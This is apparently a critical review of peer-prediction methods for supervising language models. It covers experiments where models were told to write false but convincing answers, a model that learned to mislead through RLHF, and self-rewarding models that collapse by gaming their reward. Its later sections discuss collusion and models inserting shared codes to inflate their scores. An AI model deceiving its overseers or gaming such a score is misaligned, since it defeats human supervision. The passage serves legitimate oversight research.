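A model earns nothing for a fact that only it knows, because the fact doesn't help predict any other model's answer. This is a serious limitation when the aim is to supervise a model that knows more than all the others. The slides suggest using a large and varied pool of models, so that no model can be sure it is the only one to know something. They recommend the same remedy for collusion, but call both suggestions "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

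Mutual information is also hard to measure. According to *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026), no finite set of reports gives an unbiased estimate of this version of it. When a payment rule estimates it from only a few tasks, honesty may not be the annotator's best choice, according to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025). Qiu, Carroll and Allen use the expert's probabilities instead of estimating it from counts, so their guarantee depends on how good those probabilities are.

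### Tests with honest and deceptive models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen's tests used 37,079 questions in 85 subjects. The questions came from sets such as MATH and MMLU and had been rewritten so that models answered in their own words. In the first test, the participants were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the expert was the smaller Mistral 7B. The larger models generally scored higher.

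Scores tracked accuracy much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In a separate test on individual answers, the correlation was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter judge that graded each answer directly reached 0.24. The paper attributes the low values partly to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong outcome, but that can't explain a negative correlation.

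The main test was about deception. The researchers told some copies of a model to answer informatively and others to write false but convincing answers, and they removed any text that admitted the deception. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 0.135 and 7 billion. For comparison, models of the same sizes as the experts acted as judges and graded each answer from 1 to 10.

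When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's grades were worse than random guessing at identifying honest participants. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew and still worked when participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. The researchers argue that this happens because a weak expert relies more on the source's answer, so a false answer harms its predictions more.

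However, those wide gaps came from using tiny experts, not exceptionally capable participants, so the results don't show that people could use the method to supervise a model that knows more than they do. The pattern also varied between models. An honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B outscored a deceptive copy on 79 percent of questions with a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, 44 percent with a 3-billion-parameter expert and 74 percent with an expert of its own size.

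Two further tests showed similar trends. One used equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three families. The other used MisleadLM, a model that learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF instead of being told to lie.

The share of deceptive participants mattered more. In groups of four with Mistral 7B as the expert, honest participants scored higher when only one participant was deceptive, but deceptive participants scored higher when half or more were. The payments worked better with a much smaller expert, although results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

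### Training on the score

Qiu, Carroll and Allen also used the score to repair a model they had deliberately damaged. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, which cut its accuracy from 50.8 percent to 43.1, 37.5 or 34.2 percent, depending on how long they trained it. They then applied direct preference optimization to 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, with a 135-million-parameter expert doing the scoring. Accuracy appears to have recovered to 47.7, 44.1 and 43.2 percent respectively, regaining 50 to 60 percent of the lost accuracy. Training on a judge's grades recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

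The paper concludes that peer prediction is robust to optimization pressure, but this test applied little such pressure. The pairs were fixed in advance, so the model couldn't try new answers, see their scores and find ones that exploited the expert.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) trained a model for longer on a related reward, given for matching the majority of its own answers. The model's reasoning improved at first, but it later learned to maximise the reward itself and its performance suddenly collapsed. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Co-rewarding*, also describe frequent collapses when models reward themselves without labels. A mutual-information score prevents one kind of collapse, because a model that gives the same answer to every question scores zero, but it may not prevent others.

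In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and Nie, 2026), several models answer a question, and the method combines their answers into one. It then trains more strongly on responses that have less mutual information with the combined answer. Accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points for three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. This is evidence that the signal can improve ordinary models, but it doesn't show that the signal resists deceptive ones.

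### Models that judge one another

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ask models for verdicts instead of predictions. One model writes answers, and three others, the *discriminators*, mark each answer correct or incorrect. Kong's determinant-based rule scores each discriminator against the other two. Over ten rounds, an algorithm adjusts the probabilities of the discriminators' verdicts to raise their scores, without retraining the models. A majority vote then decides the final verdict.

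| Test | Best single discriminator before | Best comparison method | Majority vote after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains on ARC-Challenge and MMLU are substantial. On GPQA, which has four options per question, the final accuracy is still below the 25 percent expected from guessing. It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the payment rule. None of the four comparison methods let the discriminators adjust to one another under a plain agreement reward, so the gains may come largely from pooling their verdicts.

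Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that the discriminators converge on honesty, but the proof assumes that each one starts close to an honest policy and stays there, so it doesn't cover a model that starts out deceptive. They also assume that the discriminators' errors are independent, on the grounds that the models run separately. But one of the discriminators is the same model that wrote the answers, and another is a version of Qwen trained by DeepSeek.

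Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a model whether two texts seem to come from the same source, as two summaries of one article do. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus 1. If the model recognises 90 percent of the same-source pairs and rejects 80 percent of the mismatched pairs, the score is 0.7.

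The tests of this method covered translation, summarization and peer review, using about 30 kinds of simulated writer, including careless and manipulative ones. On average, a pair of faithful texts outscored a pair with one problematic text 73 percent of the time. The figure was 66 percent for a judge that was also given the original text. Without the original, the judge rated the problematic writers higher in three of the ten datasets. On peer reviews, even the new method reached only 54 percent, slightly better than chance.

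Peer prediction can also score the sources a model reads. In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang and colleagues (2026) split a draft summary into claims and check each source's position on every claim. They score the sources for informative agreement, remove the unreliable ones and rewrite the summary. They report that this improves factual accuracy.

### When models share a mistake

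Separate models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all missed the same six of 46 hard science questions. The sample is small, but the shared errors tended to be confident.

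A shared mistake can make an honest answer less profitable than a false one. Suppose models judge whether drug doses are safe, and half of the doses are. Every model but one follows an outdated guideline that gives the right verdict 80 percent of the time. The remaining model knows both that guideline and the correct one. With an ideal expert, it earns an average of 0.19 per target by giving the correct verdict and 0.69 by repeating the outdated one. The outdated verdict is perfectly informative about the other models' answers, even though it is less accurate about the drugs.

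Qiu, Carroll and Allen's theorem doesn't cover this model, because the model has information about the others beyond its own answer. Free-form answers could help, because they can include more than a single "safe" or "unsafe" label. If the model gave the correct verdict and added that the old guideline gives the opposite one, it would earn 0.69 without misleading anyone.

The experiments with several model families test whether the method merely rewards similar writing. They compare honest answers with deliberate lies, so they don't cover models that answer honestly but share a misconception. Shared misconceptions might explain the negative correlation in general knowledge, but the experiments don't establish the cause.

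### Codes that raise the score

Just as annotators could all pick the longer answer, models could all end their answers with a code calculated from the question. This would make the answers easier to predict from one another but no more accurate.

Robertson and Koyejo tested four simple versions of this, including fixed padding and short codes derived from the source text. Their method still distinguished faithful from problematic summaries of Reddit posts 71 to 76 percent of the time, but all four versions raised its average score, by 0.03 to 0.11. A developer that only ranks summaries could tolerate the higher scores, but one that uses the score as a reward could end up training a model to insert codes.

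They acknowledge that their guarantee can fail when writers add "shared but unhelpful overlap", and they didn't test models that search for the overlap that earns the highest payment.

In their slides, Qiu, Carroll and Allen propose adding human participants, which would make the pool more varied and collusion harder. People may share fewer of the models' mistakes, but the developer would have to pay them and give them a reason to do the work without a chatbot.
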